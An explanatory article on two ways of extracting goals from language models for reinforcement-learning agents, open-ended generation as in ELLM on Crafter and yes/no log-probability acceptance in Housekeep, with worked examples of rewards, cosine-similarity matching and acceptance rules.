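# Two ways to get goals from a language model: open-ended generation and yes/no log-probability acceptance

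## What does it mean to extract a goal from a language model?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can supply goals to other learning systems. In a video game or a household simulator, an artificial agent can do thousands of things, most of them pointless, and a model trained on human writing carries information about which ones a person would bother with. A program can extract that information in two ways. It can have the model write down some goals, or it can ask the model about a given goal and check whether "Yes" or "No" is the more probable answer. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, named both strategies as part of a method called ELLM (Exploring with Large Language Models). They turned to language models because the usual ways of motivating an agent had problems.

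### Rewards, and the trouble with novelty

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard arrangement: an agent observes its environment, picks an action, and then receives a new observation and a number called the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

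G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the quicker route scores slightly better.

This only works if rewards turn up often enough to learn from, and often they don't. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built a maze of nine rooms with the goal in the room furthest from the start. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it in any trial. The same problem arises in commercial games. *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, by Burda and Edwards at OpenAI, reports that the early deep-learning agent DQN managed 0% of the average human score on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. An engineer can add rewards for useful intermediate steps, but has to do it by hand for every new environment.

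The usual remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the agent's own software generates. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total reward as

r_t = r_t^e + β·r_t^i

where r_t^e comes from the environment, r_t^i is the intrinsic part, and β sets its weight. Burda and colleagues used prediction error for the intrinsic part: a network predicts what the agent will observe next, and the worse the prediction, the larger the reward. In the nine-room maze this was typically enough for the agent to learn to reach the goal every time. On Atari games, with no access to the score at all, the better version of their curious agent outscored random play in 75% of games. In some, such as Ice Hockey, curiosity did worse than random play.

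Rewarding an agent for prediction error has a well-known flaw, the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. The agent can't learn to predict the next channel, so its prediction error stays high and it can collect reward indefinitely by changing channels. Learning slowed drastically, although some long runs eventually reached the goal consistently. OpenAI proposed random network distillation (RND), which it described as immune to the problem. In RND, the agent predicts the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network, which always gives the same output for the same input.

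*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports a later test with less favorable results. An RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the noisy television as an agent trained to reach a specified goal, and it continued to do so after it had found the goal. The television created many states that each counted as new. Performance suffered only modestly, with success falling by about 11% for the RND agent and 8% for the other.

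Hou and colleagues still called robustness to such noise an open problem in 2025. Their method rewards the agent for improving its predictions, so it gets no reward for static, from which it learns nothing. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) traces the same shift in the theory of curiosity, from what surprises the agent to "what the agent is coming to understand".

Du and colleagues raised a further objection, which would remain even if the agent handled noise better. Their example is an agent that tries every possible arrangement of the furniture in a house. Each arrangement is new and none is noise, but a person would want hardly any of them. People do not explore like this. When they play a video game, they assume from the start that keys open doors and ladders are for climbing. Du and colleagues cite an experiment by Dubey and colleagues in which players explored much less well once those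 meanings were removed from the game.

### Policies that take a goal, and spaces of goals

An agent can pursue goals instead of novelty. A goal-conditioned policy, written π(a | s, g), gives the probability of each action a given the current state s and a goal g, so one trained network can chop a tree or drink water depending on the goal it receives. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch et al., 2020) defines a goal as a compact representation that the policy takes as input, paired with a goal-achievement function that measures progress. The simplest such function returns 1 when the state satisfies the goal and 0 otherwise. In the standard problem, engineers write both the goals and the reward functions in advance. The paper calls agents that generate their own "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end".

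The goal space is the set of all goals an agent could receive in an environment. Some goal spaces are small. Colas and colleagues describe systems in which the agent chooses from a short list of objectives, such as reaching a guitar or a key. A person can write a reward for each objective on such a list and train the agent on all of them.

Other goal spaces are large but delimitable, meaning that a program can list every goal in advance, though checking the list by hand would be tedious. In Housekeep, a simulated home where a robot puts misplaced objects where they belong, the goal space is every pairing of an object with a receptacle. A house with 100 objects and 50 receptacles would yield 5,000 pairings, most of them silly, such as keeping a vase in the kitchen sink.

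A goal space is unbounded when a goal can be any sentence. "Sort objects by size" is a goal, and so is opening a yellow door after a purple one. Adding a condition to a goal makes a new goal, so no list of goals can be complete.

A list of goals does not determine which ones the agent should practise. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that choose goals by learning progress, the improvement in their success rate on each goal. Measuring this directly means periodically stopping to test the agent on every goal, which is impractical when there are many goals. The paper reports that earlier methods either worked only in small, low-dimensional goal spaces or relied on an expert to group the goals. Its system uses a language model to estimate progress across goals with similar meanings. But the agent would still need another source of knowledge about what people value,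 because even a perfect estimate of learning progress would only identify goals it can get better at, and these may include useless ones such as putting vases in sinks.

### What a language model computes

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones: given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words. The text that a user or a program supplies is the prompt. For the prompt "So long and thanks for", Jurafsky and Martin give these illustrative probabilities, shown here with their natural logarithms, the log-probabilities:

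| Next token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | −0.82 |
| the | 0.33 | −1.11 |
| your | 0.15 | −1.90 |
| that | 0.08 | −2.53 |

A program can use these numbers in two ways. One is to write text by sampling. The program assigns the range from 0 to 0.44 to "all", the next 0.33 to "the", and so on down the table, then draws a random number between 0 and 1. A draw of 0.60 produces "the". The program adds that token to the prompt, has the model compute new probabilities, and draws again. Another run with different draws may produce a different sentence.

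The program can also compute the probability of a given continuation without a random draw. For "your", it is 0.15. For a longer string, the program multiplies probabilities. If "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" has probability 0.77 after "all", then "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77 ≈ 0.34. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, here −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08, and avoids products too small for a computer to store. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text.

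When a question has a fixed set of answers, a program can choose one by comparing the probabilities a language model assigns to them, without generating any text. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a prompt about the sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan". The program picks "positive" or "negative", whichever is more probable as the next token. They add that a prompt often works better if it includes a few solved examples, which is known as few-shot prompting. According to them, the examples seem to help mainly by showing the task and the format of the answer.

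Extracting a goal from a language model means using the model's probabilities over text to decide what an agent will earn reward for. The goal need not already exist in the model. The program may sample the goal as a string, or it may take a string that someone else wrote and present it to the model as a question.

### The ELLM loop

ELLM trains an agent without any reward from the environment, in a phase called pretraining, and researchers then test how well the agent copes with particular tasks. At each time step of pretraining the method runs through the same cycle:

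1. A captioner, a piece of software that describes states in words, turns the agent's current observation into text. In a game the caption might list water, grass and a cow.
2. The language model receives a prompt containing the caption, and the program obtains a set of suggested goals, such as "drink water" and "attack cow".
3. The program deletes any goal that the agent has already achieved in the current episode, an episode being one run of the environment from start to finish.
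4. The agent acts, and another captioner describes what it has just done.
5. A smaller language model, SentenceBERT, converts that description and each remaining goal into vectors. The program measures how close they are by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way.
6. If the best match exceeds a threshold T, the agent receives that similarity as its reward. Otherwise it receives nothing. A learning algorithm then updates the policy.

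Let E be the conversion into vectors, c the caption of the agent's latest step, and g₁ … g_k the goals. The reward is the largest value of cos(E(c), E(g_i)) if that value is above the threshold T, and 0 otherwise. If the agent attacks the cow, the caption "attack cow" matches a goal exactly, so the reward is 1. The program then removes that goal, so attacking a second cow earns no reward until the next episode.

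The method depends on this deletion. When Du and colleagues turned it off, the agent learned to repeat a small set of easy goals and stopped exploring widely. ELLM therefore keeps a preference for novelty but applies it only to goals obtained from the language model. Du and colleagues trained some policies that could read the goals and some that could not. Those that could not still learn from the goals, because the goals determine their reward.

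The method needs text descriptions, which must come from the environment or from a captioner trained to produce them. The behaviour worth learning must also be expressible in language. Du and colleagues expect little benefit for fine-grained manipulation, where the kind of common sense found in text is of little use.

Du and colleagues also want the goals to be diverse, sensible and feasible. Diversity matters because nobody knows during pretraining which task will come later, and a wider range of goals is more likely to include one that resembles it. Sensible goals are both possible (chopping a tree, not drinking one) and things people would want to do (drinking water, not walking into lava). Feasible goals can be achieved in the present situation, so "chop a tree" should appear only when a tree is in view. Du and colleagues expected a model to provide diversity and common sense even without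 information about the agent's situation. Feasibility depends on the caption, so ELLM queries the model about the current state instead of making a single list of goals at the start.

### The two strategies, and when each is supposed to fit

In open-ended generation, the model suggests goals in its own words, without a list to choose from. In yes/no acceptance, which Du and colleagues call "closed-form", the program asks the model whether the agent should pursue a candidate goal and accepts the goal if "Yes" has a higher log-probability than "No".

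Du and colleagues recommend open-ended generation for open-ended exploration and yes/no acceptance for environments with "large but delimitable goal spaces". In a discussion of social harms, they also mention that yes/no acceptance with a carefully restricted list of goals keeps harmful suggestions away from the agent, since nothing off the list can become a goal.

Du and colleagues give their advice on which method suits which task in a single sentence, without an argument. The reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Yes/no acceptance requires a list of goals to ask about, while open-ended generation produces only a few suggestions at a time and may never cover most of a long list. But the experiments do not test this advice, because they used open-ended generation in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, and yes/no acceptance in Housekeep, and never compared the two on the same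 task.

Crafter is not clearly open-ended either. In the modified version, the agent has 260 possible actions, built from a fixed set of verbs and nouns, and in the main experiments the captions that earn reward are the names of those actions. A program could have asked the model a yes/no question about each of the 260. The advice is best read as a design judgement based on language models from 2022 or earlier. Whether it holds depends on how often a "Yes" is right, how many worthwhile goals a model leaves out when it writes freely, and how much compute it takes to ask about every item on a long list.

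## How does open-ended generation produce goals?

Du and colleagues tried open-ended generation in Crafter, a game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools, looks for food and water, and fights zombies on a map that the game generates anew each time. Crafter has no single objective, but it tracks 22 achievements, from collecting a sapling to mining a diamond, and many of them depend on earlier ones.

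The original game has 17 actions. The effect of one of them, "do", depends on what the player is facing, so it means drink in front of water and attack in front of a zombie. Du and colleagues thought this gave the agent too much help, so they replaced "do" with explicit verb-noun pairs, which raised the count to 260. (The figure seems to come from 13 verbs times 20 options, which are 19 nouns or none. Six of the verbs, such as "sleep", never take a noun, so there are probably about 139 distinct actions.) Their agent can try to drink a furnace or eat a zombie, which makes a language model's knowledge of which pairs make sense useful. They also made fights easier and cut the wood needed for a crafting table from two pieces to one. Undoing those two changes did not alter the ranking of the methods.

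### From the screen to a list of goals

In Crafter, the captioner uses the simulator's record of what each visible square contains. The caption lists the kinds of things in view, the items the player carries, and any pressing need, such as hunger. It gives no counts or positions, so one tree and a whole forest produce the same caption. This limits what the agent can learn. One of Du and colleagues' test tasks was to plant two saplings in a row, and they note that even a highly skilled agent could not have learned it beforehand, because the captions cannot describe a row.

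The program puts the caption into a prompt that opens with eight verbs (sleep, eat, attack, chop, drink, place, make, mine) but no nouns, so the model has to take those from the caption or from its own knowledge. The prompt then has a short instruction to suggest the best actions given what the player sees and carries, followed by two worked examples. Each example has a scene, the question "What do you do?" and some suitable answers. In one, the player sees a plant, a tree and a skeleton, and the answers are to eat the plant, chop the tree and attack the skeleton. In the other, the player carries a plant and sees water, grass, a cow and a diamond. The answers are to drink the water, chop the grass, attack the cow and place the plant. They leave out the diamond, which takes an iron pickaxe to mine. The prompt ends with the agent's current caption and the same question.

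Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code, then continues the text with a list in the format of the examples, and the program adopts each item as a goal. No step checks whether the game allows each action, so "place lava" becomes a goal even though no player can do it.

At 0.02 seconds per query, querying the language model at every time step would take about 27 hours over a training run of five million steps, so Du and colleagues stored the answers and reused them. By the end of the project, their runs made almost no new queries. However, a goal missing from a stored answer presumably stays missing whenever the same caption comes up again.

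### From a written goal to a reward

The reward depends on how close the vector of a goal, E(g), is to the vector of the caption for the agent's latest step, E(c). Their cosine similarity is

Δ(c, g) = E(c)·E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom divides by their lengths, so only their directions matter.

Real sentence vectors have hundreds of entries, but this invented example uses two. Suppose Codex has suggested "chop tree", with the vector (3, 4), and "drink water", with the vector (−3, 4). The agent chops grass instead, and the caption "chop grass" has the vector (4, 3). All three vectors have length 5.

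- Similarity to "chop tree": (4×3 + 3×4) / 25 = 0.96
- Similarity to "drink water": (4×(−3) + 3×4) / 25 = 0

Only the best match counts, which here is 0.96. The agent earns 0.96 for chopping the wrong thing if the threshold is 0.5, but nothing if it is 0.99.

The threshold therefore determines how open-ended the method is. Mantiuk and Grotehans, two students who re-implemented ELLM with the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct, set it at 0.99. The language model can still generate any text, but at this threshold a goal can earn reward only if its wording is almost identical to the name of an action in the game. A lower threshold would let the agent earn reward for goals worded differently, such as "cut down a tree", but would also allow mistakes like the one in the example.

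### What Codex suggested and what the agent learned

Du and colleagues sorted the goals into four kinds and compared the ones Codex suggested with the ones that earned the agent a reward:

| Kind of goal | Examples | Share of suggested goals | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | chop tree, place plant | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Wrong for the situation | make a crafting table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% |
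| Against common sense | mine grass, attack plant | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Impossible in the game | make path, place lava | 5.0% | 0% |

The agent can't earn a reward for an impossible goal, such as placing lava, because it can't complete the goal in the game. Most goals that are wrong for the situation also earn nothing. A few are rewarded because the program checks only that the agent tried the action in front of the right object, so trying to mine stone without a pickaxe can count as success.

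However, nothing stops an agent from "mining" grass. If the game had only removed the goals that the agent couldn't achieve, senseless goals would have made up about 20% of the rewards, but they made up 32%. Du and colleagues don't explain the excess. Senseless goals may be easier to achieve, because the agent only has to face an object and act, while a crafting table requires wood.

The ELLM agent unlocked about six achievements per episode, even though about a third of its rewards went to nonsense. An "oracle" that always received sensible, feasible goals, with exact rewards, reached nine. Random network distillation and two other novelty-seeking methods all stayed below three on average. The most informative comparison is with one of those other two, which rewarded the agent once per episode for any action tried on the right object, including "drink tree". It therefore favored new goals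 as ELLM did, but without a language model to select the ones worth pursuing.

Du and colleagues then tested whether the pretraining helped with particular tasks, such as making a wood sword. Continuing to train the same network worked badly for every method, including the oracle, and the agents often forgot even how to move. The researchers instead trained a new agent and drew half of its random exploratory moves from the pretrained one. This way, ELLM was the only method that had some success on all seven tasks, although results varied widely across tasks and runs.

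### How much came from the prompt

The two worked examples in the prompt contain seven actions. Codex's suggestions included all seven, and six of them were among the ten good actions that earned the agent reward. The researchers had therefore already written most of the useful goals into the prompt.

Du and colleagues also report counts that are less favorable to Codex than the table. Codex suggested 51 different actions, 15 of them good. Seven of the 51 came from the prompt, leaving 44 that Codex supplied itself, of which 8 were good. The 64.9% figure must count repetitions, with Codex writing a few sensible goals, including those from the prompt, far more often than the odd ones. This hardly matters for a game whose rules a researcher already knows. But in an unfamiliar environment nobody could write the examples confidently, so 8 out of 44 is probably the better guide to what the model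 would add.

In a preliminary experiment, Du and colleagues wrote a second prompt with a single worked example containing only two goals. They replaced the missing examples with nine numbered rules, including instructions to use knowledge of Minecraft and to avoid undesirable suggestions such as eating a skeleton. Good suggestions fell to 34.1%, and impossible ones rose from 5.0% to 24.5%. Among the goals that earned reward, 54.8% now went against common sense. The agent still did about as well in pretraining as with the first prompt, and they concluded that accurate suggestions and successful exploration are not strictly correlated.

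The method's reward rule can explain this. An impossible goal is never rewarded, so its only harm is to take up a place on the list. A senseless goal is rewarded only once per episode, so the agent must then look for reward elsewhere. The measure of success matters too, because it counts achievements and does not penalize attacking plants. A household robot that spent half its effort on pointless actions would be judged more harshly. The experiment also shows that accuracy depends on the prompt as well as the model, since the same task gave 65% with one prompt and 34% with another.

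Later work found the same loose connection between the accuracy of goals and the agent's results. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (Liu, Huan and colleagues, 2025) describes DLLM, a system whose agent learns to predict the game and practises in imagined sequences of play. On top of the game's own rewards, the agent earns similarity-based rewards for goals from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Scripts checked the goals from a million training samples in Crafter. Of GPT-4's goals, 38.8% were wrong for the situation and 10.8% went against common sense, compared with 20.6% and 8.3% of GPT-3.5's. Yet the agent trained with GPT-4's goals had the higher Crafter score after a million steps, at 26.4% compared with 24.4%.

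The score combines the success rates s₁ … s₂₂ on the 22 achievements, in per cent, as

score = exp( (1/22) Σ ln(1 + s_i) ) − 1

which makes progress on a rare achievement count for more than the same progress on a common one. Liu and colleagues credit GPT-4's more adventurous suggestions. Of its goals, 38.2% were things the agent could do at that moment but had not yet done in the episode, against 17.4% for GPT-3.5. The category "wrong for the situation" is also a crude one. It puts a goal that makes no sense in the same class as one that is merely early, such as making a pickaxe just before the agent has enough wood. DLLM can still reward an early goal if the agent reaches it within the next few steps.

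Information about the situation still matters. When Liu and colleagues had the model produce goals without any information about the agent, the Crafter score fell from 26.4% to 19.2%. In HomeGrid, a simulated house where each situation has one correct answer, GPT-4's goals were correct 52.6% of the time with ordinary captions and 66.9% when the captions gave the location and state of every object. The fuller captions removed less than a third of the errors, so the rest must come from the model or from the way the prompt explains the task.

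The learning algorithm can also matter more than the goals. Liu and colleagues ran ELLM in Minecraft itself, with goals obtained in the same way as for their own method, DLLM. ELLM collected an average reward of 0.3, where each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond was worth 1. DLLM collected 10.0, and DreamerV3, a strong learning system with no language model, collected 9.1.

### The missing pickaxe

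Senseless goals did little damage in Crafter, but Codex also never suggested making a wood pickaxe, and that omission may have done a lot. Du and colleagues warn that missing a goal like this can permanently keep the agent from learning a key skill. The agent may still make a pickaxe by accident, but it gets no reward that would teach it to do so again.

The damage also affects later achievements. A player needs a wood pickaxe to collect stone or coal, stone to make the furnace and stone tools, a stone pickaxe to collect iron, and an iron pickaxe to collect diamonds. The wood pickaxe and the achievements that directly or indirectly require it make up 11 of the 22 achievements.

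Du and colleagues attribute errors of this sort to missing knowledge of the particular game. The prompt may also have contributed, because it lists "make" as a valid verb but neither worked example uses it, and the text never mentions a pickaxe. The percentages in the table describe only the goals that Codex wrote, so they could not have revealed the omission. A model could suggest only good goals and still leave out one that half the game depends on, and a person would have to know already that the goal belonged on the list to notice it was missing.

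Du and colleagues propose several remedies. A designer could add a reward for novelty to encourage the agent to try things the model overlooked, include the agent's past achievements or facts about the game in the prompt, or train the model further on data from the task.

### Errors in matching goals to actions

So far the captions of the agent's actions have been perfect because the program took them from the game. A robot in a real kitchen can't get captions this way, so Du and colleagues trained a captioner on 847 human-written descriptions and 900 synthetic ones. It produced sentences such as "You collected a sapling from the ground", while the old captioner gave the name of an action. Because these sentences rarely match a goal word for word, the researchers lowered the threshold for a match to 0.5.

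They then checked which rewards each achievement triggered. On average, the program missed 11% of the goals the agent had achieved. It missed every instance of "chop grass" because people had described that action by its result, collecting a sapling, and the similarity between "collect sapling" and "chop grass" was too low to count as a match.

False positives were also common, especially among achievements that shared words such as "wood", "stone" or "collect". When the agent chopped a tree, the program would very probably reward it for "chop grass" as well as "chop tree". Chopping a tree would therefore have been a better way to earn the "chop grass" reward than chopping grass. Over three runs, performance dropped with the learned captioner but remained fairly good.

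Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied why cosine similarity makes such mistakes. Their example is the instructions "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill", which share nearly all their words but lead to very different results. They tested reward models that compare images or video of the agent's behaviour with a written instruction. The similarity stayed high when they put "do not" in front of the instruction, swapped the order of two steps, or removed one of them.

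Huang and colleagues also found that rewarding the wrong behaviour did more harm than failing to reward the right one. Missing a reward leaves an agent no worse off than if there had been no reward, but a mistaken reward teaches it that it is closer to its goal than it is, and it may settle for whatever easy action brings the reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, their agents learned to collect reward for simple actions such as moving in a certain direction. To reduce this problem, they give a fixed reward or nothing, instead of a graded similarity score, and give less weight to signals that are likely to be noise.

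They also report that ELLM's agent did no better than novelty-seeking agents in the unmodified version of Crafter. They describe the modified game as having a smaller action space, which is puzzling because Du and colleagues enlarged it from 17 actions to 260. But they are right that ELLM took its captions from the game's internal state, and Du and colleagues checked only their simplifications to fights and to the materials needed for a table. The critics' own tests used instructions written by experts, so the failures they found lie in the reward and would persist even if a language model suggested perfect goals.

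### Goals in a structured form

Newer systems reduce these errors by giving the model less freedom in how it states a goal. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, SGRL, in which the model writes a program that produces goals instead of listing goals itself at each step. SGRL gives the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 a description of Crafter and has it design the program, complete it, and then review and correct the code. The finished program reads a caption and returns three goals with priority weights, which the language model revises every two million steps.

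A second model, DeepSeek-V3, selects the actions that could help achieve each goal, and SGRL blocks the others for part of the training. After ten million steps, an agent with a looser, adjustable form of blocking scored 43.9%, compared with 38.5% for one under strict blocking. An agent without priorities among its goals scored 35.3%.

The main comparison used five million training steps in Craftax-Classic, a faster version of Crafter. It included ELLM, with DeepSeek-V3 in place of Codex, and PPO, a standard learning algorithm that does not use a language model.

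| Method | Score | Deepest level of achievement reached (of 8) | Game steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGRL | 33.8% | 8 | 1,850 |
| ELLM with DeepSeek-V3 | 28.4% | 6 | 90 |
| PPO | 24.8% | 6 | 13,530 |

SGRL's agent collected its first diamond after about 3.7 million steps, and neither of the other agents collected one. The comparison puts ELLM at some disadvantage, because Qi and colleagues limited it to one query every 200 steps to save time and money. Human experts score 50.5%.

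SGRL can't omit the wood pickaxe as ELLM did, because SGRL's prompt names it. The prompt lists all 22 achievements and the materials and equipment that each tool requires. Some of SGRL's advantage must therefore come from facts that Codex didn't have.

Fan, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much such facts help. Before training starts, a language model reads the research paper that introduced Crafter and part of the game's code, and turns them into a graph of 22 goals. Arrows show which goals depend on others. For example, making a wood sword requires both wood and a table, while defeating a zombie requires either a wood or a stone sword. During play, a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, proposes plans of three goals each, all from the graph, and further calls to the model criticise and revise them. The system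 detects completed goals with a set of rules instead of text similarity. The rules compare the game before and after each step, so if the number of stones in the inventory has gone up, the agent has collected stone.

This agent scored 17.6% after one million steps and 29.6% after five million. Its one-million-step score fell to 14.8% without the graph and 13.1% without any information about the game. The underlying learning algorithm scored 14.9% without a language model, so goals from a 2025 model that was given no information about Crafter brought no measurable benefit over ordinary training on the game's rewards. Du and colleagues reported a more favourable result, but their agents received no rewards from the game, so even rough advice could help them more. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on having detailed information about the environment in advance.

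Training the model can also supply the missing knowledge. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models*, observe that models without such training often need carefully designed prompts and may still give inconsistent or unsuitable goals. They used a dataset of preferred goals drawn from play in Craftax-Classic to train a model that takes both images and text. Their agent collected diamonds earlier than the best previous methods and scored highest.

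The graph of Fan and colleagues turns goal generation into a choice from a list. Such a list can be much longer than 22 goals. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists 136 goals for Craftax-Classic and 512 for the much larger full game of Craftax.

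## How does yes/no acceptance work?

A program using yes/no acceptance queries the language model about each goal on a list in turn, whether the list has 22 goals or 512. The model's answers can be wrong, and its error rate determines whether the method is useful.

### The acceptance rule

Let g be a candidate goal and x the rest of the prompt, which may include instructions, solved examples and a description of the situation. The program accepts g if

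log p(Yes | x, g) > log p(No | x, g)

where p(Yes | x, g) is the probability of "Yes" as the next token. Moving both terms to one side gives the yes/no log-odds:

L(g) = log p(Yes | x, g) − log p(No | x, g)

The program accepts the goal if L(g) is above zero. With natural logarithms, a log-odds of 1 means "Yes" is about 2.7 times as probable as "No".

Some programs work with a probability instead. They ignore all other tokens and rescale the two answers so that they add up to 1:

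q(g) = p(Yes | x, g) / [ p(Yes | x, g) + p(No | x, g) ] = 1 / (1 + e^(−L(g)))

The rescaled probability q(g) rises with the log-odds L(g) and equals 0.5 when L(g) is 0, so a threshold of 0 on L accepts exactly the same goals as a threshold of 0.5 on q. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) used the same rule to get answers from 35 models about 4,407 everyday statements, taking whichever of "yes" and "no" was more probable.

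In yes/no acceptance, the goal is already in the prompt, and the program compares only the probabilities of the two short answers that could follow it. The probability of the goal's own wording therefore doesn't affect the result. Candidate scoring, by contrast, ranks goals by the probability of their text, which puts long or unusual goals at a disadvantage because every extra word lowers the probability of the whole string.

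### Spellings, and answers that are neither

A language model has no single token for the answer "yes". "Yes", "yes" and " Yes" with a space in front are usually separate tokens, each with its own probability. Suppose a program asks whether a robot should store a lantern on a shelf, and the model gives these invented probabilities:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| " Yes" | 0.30 |
| " yes" | 0.13 |
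| "Yes" | 0.02 |
| " No" | 0.34 |
| " no" | 0.03 |
| "No" | 0.01 |
| All other tokens | 0.17 |

A program that counts only " Yes" and " No" gets log-odds of ln(0.30/0.34) = −0.13 and rejects the goal. Adding up the probabilities of each answer's spellings gives 0.45 for yes and 0.38 for no. The log-odds are now ln(0.45/0.38) = 0.17, the rescaled probability is 0.45/0.83 = 0.54, and the program accepts the goal. The program has to add the probabilities before taking the logarithm, because adding log-probabilities would multiply the probabilities.

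Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, a benchmark for methods that explain the behaviour of language models, write the general version with two sets of tokens, T_yes and T_no:

q = Σ p(t) over t in T_yes / Σ p(t) over t in T_yes or T_no

They also report the bottom of this fraction, the total probability of giving either answer, which is 0.83 in the lantern example. The total matters because rescaling hides it. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.03 and "No" 0.01, the rescaled probability of yes is 0.75 and the rule would accept the goal, even though the model would write something else, such as "It depends", 96% of the time.

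*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) flags a result if the valid answers among the five most probable tokens have a combined probability below 0.90, and excludes it from any analysis that needs the full distribution. The lantern example would fall below this cut-off.

The wording of the prompt can raise the total probability of "yes" and "no". One of the prompts in *ALMANACS* describes an assistant that always gives a simple yes or no, and ends with "Answer:", so that the next token should be the answer. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, also starts the model's reply with "Answer:", adds up the probabilities of each answer with and without a leading space, and keeps the total as a check on the format. The problem may be small for models trained to follow instructions, since *Language Model Probabilities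 are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) reports that they put almost all of their probability on the listed options. But the check takes almost no extra computation when the program already has the probabilities, which not every provider supplies.

### Tidying a room in Housekeep

Du and colleagues used yes/no acceptance in Housekeep, a benchmark in which a robot must tidy a house without being told where objects belong. Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022), who created the benchmark, based the correct placements on the judgments of 372 participants. They showed each participant an object and a room, and asked them to sort the room's receptacles (surfaces such as shelves, counters and tables) into three groups: places where the object would be in a tidy house, places where it might be in an untidy one, and places where it was unlikely to be. They collected ten answers for each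 combination of object and room. A placement counts as correct if more than half of the participants who judged it put the receptacle in the first group.

In the full benchmark, houses average seven or eight rooms, and each has between 19 and 78 receptacles. Du and colleagues simplified it to four tasks, each with one room and five misplaced objects. The robot's actions are much more basic than the Crafter agent's. It can move forward a little, turn, look up or down, and pick up or put down an object, so each goal takes many actions.

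The program obtains goals as follows:

1. A captioner lists the objects in view, the receptacle each one is in, and every receptacle the robot has seen so far.
2. The program pairs every object with every receptacle.
3. For each pair, it asks text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, whether the object belongs there, and applies the acceptance rule.
4. If an object is not in an accepted receptacle, picking it up becomes a goal. If the robot is holding an object, putting it in any accepted receptacle becomes a goal.

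The prompt casts the model as a robot in a house and gives three solved examples, beginning with "Should you store a dirty spoon in/on the chair: No." The other two answer "Yes" for a mixing bowl in the dishwasher and a clean sock in the drawer. The bowl answer is debatable, since many people wash bowls in the dishwasher but store them in a cupboard. None of the three objects appears in the tasks, so the model has to supply the answers itself, whereas the Crafter prompt contained most of the goals that turned out to be useful.

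### What a stored answer leaves out

The question in step 3 names an object and a receptacle but does not describe the situation. In the notation of the rule, x is the same every time, so L(g) depends only on g. The program can query the model about each pair once, store the answer, and reuse it throughout training and in later runs. In a hypothetical room with 5 objects and 20 receptacles, 100 queries would be enough for millions of time steps, though the number of queries grows with the number of pairs.

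Storing answers also does less harm here than in open-ended generation, where a stored list can lack a goal that a second query would have produced. The yes/no comparison involves no random draw, so repeating a query gives practically the same result. Small numerical differences can still change a decision, as happened for 1 of 500 decisions when Lin ran the same prompts twice.

However, a stored answer doesn't change with the situation. If the model accepts the shelf as a place for the lantern, the shelf stays accepted even when it is full or the lantern is broken. The current situation affects only which pairs are on the list and which of the two kinds of goal apply. The list has no pairs for a receptacle the robot hasn't seen yet, and the robot gets no goal to pick up an object that is already in an accepted place.

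Storing one answer per goal is adequate for Housekeep, because where a lantern belongs rarely depends on what else is going on. It would work badly in Crafter, where making a table is a good goal only when the player has wood, so a single stored answer would sometimes be wrong. The program could add the caption to the question, but it would then need a separate answer for every combination of goal and caption.

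### How often the answers were right

Du and colleagues compared the model's answers with the placements that people had chosen:

| Task | Misplaced objects | Correct placements recognised | Wrong placements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | peppermint, lamp, lantern, herring fillets, vase | 85.7% | 93.8% |
| 2 | lamp, sparkling water, plant, candle holder, mustard bottle | 87.5% | 90.1% |
| 3 | pack of Pepsi cans, electric heater, helmet, golf ball, fruit snack | 50% | 94.0% |
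| 4 | chocolate, ramekin, pan, shredder, knife | 66.7% | 87.6% |

The model was consistently good at rejecting silly placements, such as a vase in the kitchen sink, but much less consistent at recognising good ones. The first column of percentages probably rests on very few cases, since its values match fractions such as 6/7, 7/8, 1/2 and 2/3. Du and colleagues point out that each false rejection lowers the rate a lot because few placements are correct.

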